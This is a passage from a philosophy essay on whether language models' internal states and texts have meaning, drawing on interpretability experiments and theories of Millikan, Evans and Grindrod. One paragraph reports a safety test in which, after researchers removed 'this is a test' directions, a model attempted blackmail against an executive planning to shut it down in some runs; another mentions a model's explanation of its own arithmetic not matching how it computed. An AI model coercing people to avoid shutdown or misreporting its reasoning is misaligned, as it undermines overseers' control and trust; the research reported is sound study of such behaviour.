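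Even so, some of a model's states need nothing beyond the output to be correct or satisfied. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens detected "fight" when the model was at the start of the second line. When the team replaced it with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the state influenced the choice of "coming" or "morning" before the rhyme appeared. In Millikan's terms, the state is at least partly a directive representation. It directs the rest of the model to end the line with a certain word, and it is satisfied if the line does.

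A better candidate for a reader is the model as it rereads its own text. After each token, the model adds the token to the text and uses the longer text to produce the next one, so a calculation can go through several written steps. To find 17 × 24, a model might write

17 × 20 = 340

17 × 4 = 68

340 + 68 = 408.

If the model wrote 350 in the first line, it could do the last addition perfectly and still get the wrong answer, 418. The written number is a signal from an earlier stage to a later one, and it can be false even when the later stage uses it correctly.

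Gurnee and colleagues have evidence that models rely on such notes. They removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Their explanation is that the written reasoning held the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to hold in its activations.

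Attention heads can read activations from earlier tokens, so these activations pass from one stage to the next along with the text. In one experiment, the team added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations while the model read a question about whether someone had implanted a thought in it. The model could often name the word afterwards. The team then disabled the 1 per cent of attention heads in the relevant layers that were best at passing on lens directions. At one strength of the added signal, this reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. Disabling the selected heads changed the model's most probable next token at only 5 per cent of positions in ordinary texts. These heads therefore come close to being a channel between an earlier producer and a later consumer.

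Dehaene and colleagues observe that a transformer, unlike a brain, has no self-sustaining activity within a single pass, but that feeding its output tokens back in as input partly makes up for this. The drawback for a theory of content is that this loop can run without any contact with the world. If a model gives the wrong date for a bridge's construction, rereading its output any number of times may not expose the error.

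An agent with tools can find out that one of its internal states is false. Suppose an agent repairing a program represents the fault as being in line 40. It changes that line and runs the program, which fails again with a message about line 52. The change failed because the agent's internal state was false, and the message leads it to do something else. The agent therefore has a feedback loop through the world, in which its next action depends on the result of the last. If its developers also trained it on the results of such actions, it comes close to meeting the conditions for a reader made up of other readers.

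Some evidence suggests that these states can guide what an agent does. In one test, an assistant with access to email discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. Researchers then removed the model's internal directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model then mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds.

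The situation was a test, so the representation the team removed was true. Removing it changed both what the model said about its situation and what it tried to do. However, the executive was not real, and the model could not learn from the consequences. The experiment shows that the signal affects action, but not that success in the world ever shaped that effect.

| Candidate | What it responds to | What its response produces | What comes back to it |
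|---|---|---|---|
| The step that selects a token | the final probabilities | one token | nothing |
| The model rereading its text | its earlier words and activations | more text | its own words, whether true or false |
| An agent with tools | the same, and the results of using the tools | changes to files, messages or objects | what happened as a result |

The agent is the best of these candidates, but it still falls short of an animal in ways that matter to Cao. Dehaene and colleagues point out that Claude has no body that could give it pleasure or pain, and that its long-term connections do not change because of a conversation. So although an agent can correct its mistakes during a task, success won't make it more likely to act the same way tomorrow unless someone trains it further. It also seems to gain nothing for itself. This counts against it on Cao's view, but not on theories that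 require a reader only to have a function.

### People who read the text

In an ordinary chat, a person often acts on the model's output and reports the result. For example, someone asks why their tap is dripping, replaces the washer as the chatbot suggests, and reports that the tap still drips. The person is the one who can act on the advice and who benefits if it is right. So the text would have a reader even if nothing inside the model counted as one.

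Grindrod thinks this distinction between the text and the model's internal states has been neglected. Philosophers have mostly asked whether language models satisfy theories of mental content, such as theories about perceptions and beliefs. He accepts that the basic models probably don't. But we can also ask whether their outputs satisfy theories of linguistic content, which explain how words and sentences get their meanings. If an ant happened to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand, it would not have said anything about Nero. Grindrod argues that a language model is more like an ordinary speaker than the ant, because it draws on a language that already exists.

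He uses two theories to make the case. One is Gareth Evans's account of names, which uses "producer" and "consumer" in a special sense. Producers know the bearer of a name, and their dealings with that person or place keep the name connected to it. Consumers use the name without this acquaintance, as we do when we talk about Aristotle. On this account, a language model can use the name of a village meaningfully as a consumer, but it can't be a producer.

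The other theory is Millikan's account of public language. She holds that words survive because people keep copying them from one another, and that people do this because using the words helps both speakers and hearers often enough. If a chatbot writes "It will rain this afternoon", the words come from that history of copying. Someone who takes an umbrella responds to them in the usual way, which helps only if it rains. The sentence is therefore false if the afternoon is dry, and we can say so without knowing the model's activations.

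This is convincing for the ant, whose tracks aren't copies of anything. It is harder to see how Millikan's theory excludes a parrot, whose sounds are copies of words that people use. Grindrod emphasises that language models are sensitive to much more than the sounds or shapes of words. For example, probes have found information in them about parts of speech and about which expressions refer to the same thing. This distinguishes them from the parrot, but it concerns how a model produces words. The parrot's "hello" may be an English word too, even though the parrot is not greeting anyone.

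Other philosophers would say that the chatbot's sentence has only a borrowed meaning. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald reserve the term "basic meaning" for words produced by an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. Grindrod wants to find out whether something without such states can still use words meaningfully in its own right, and he objects that this definition settles the question in advance. Both sides can agree that the forecast is an English sentence about rain, but they disagree about whether the model is in any way responsible for its meaning.

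People who read meaningful text tend to assume that a mind produced it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this tendency linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Users already attributed understanding to ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Freire's team adds that if newer systems converse more coherently, this may only strengthen the illusion. They think we need evidence about how a system works before we attribute understanding to it, though they do not claim that every such attribution is wrong.

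Grindrod's argument supports this caution, because it makes the meaning of a sentence independent of what happens inside the system that wrote it. If a chatbot writes "I was thinking of lightning", the sentence means what it would mean from anyone else. Whether an internal state lies behind it is a separate question, which researchers can sometimes answer. In the experiment with implanted words, the model's report of lightning did depend on a state that the researchers had put there. By contrast, Dehaene and colleagues mention earlier work in which a language model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had found the answer. A person could still add correctly by following that explanation.
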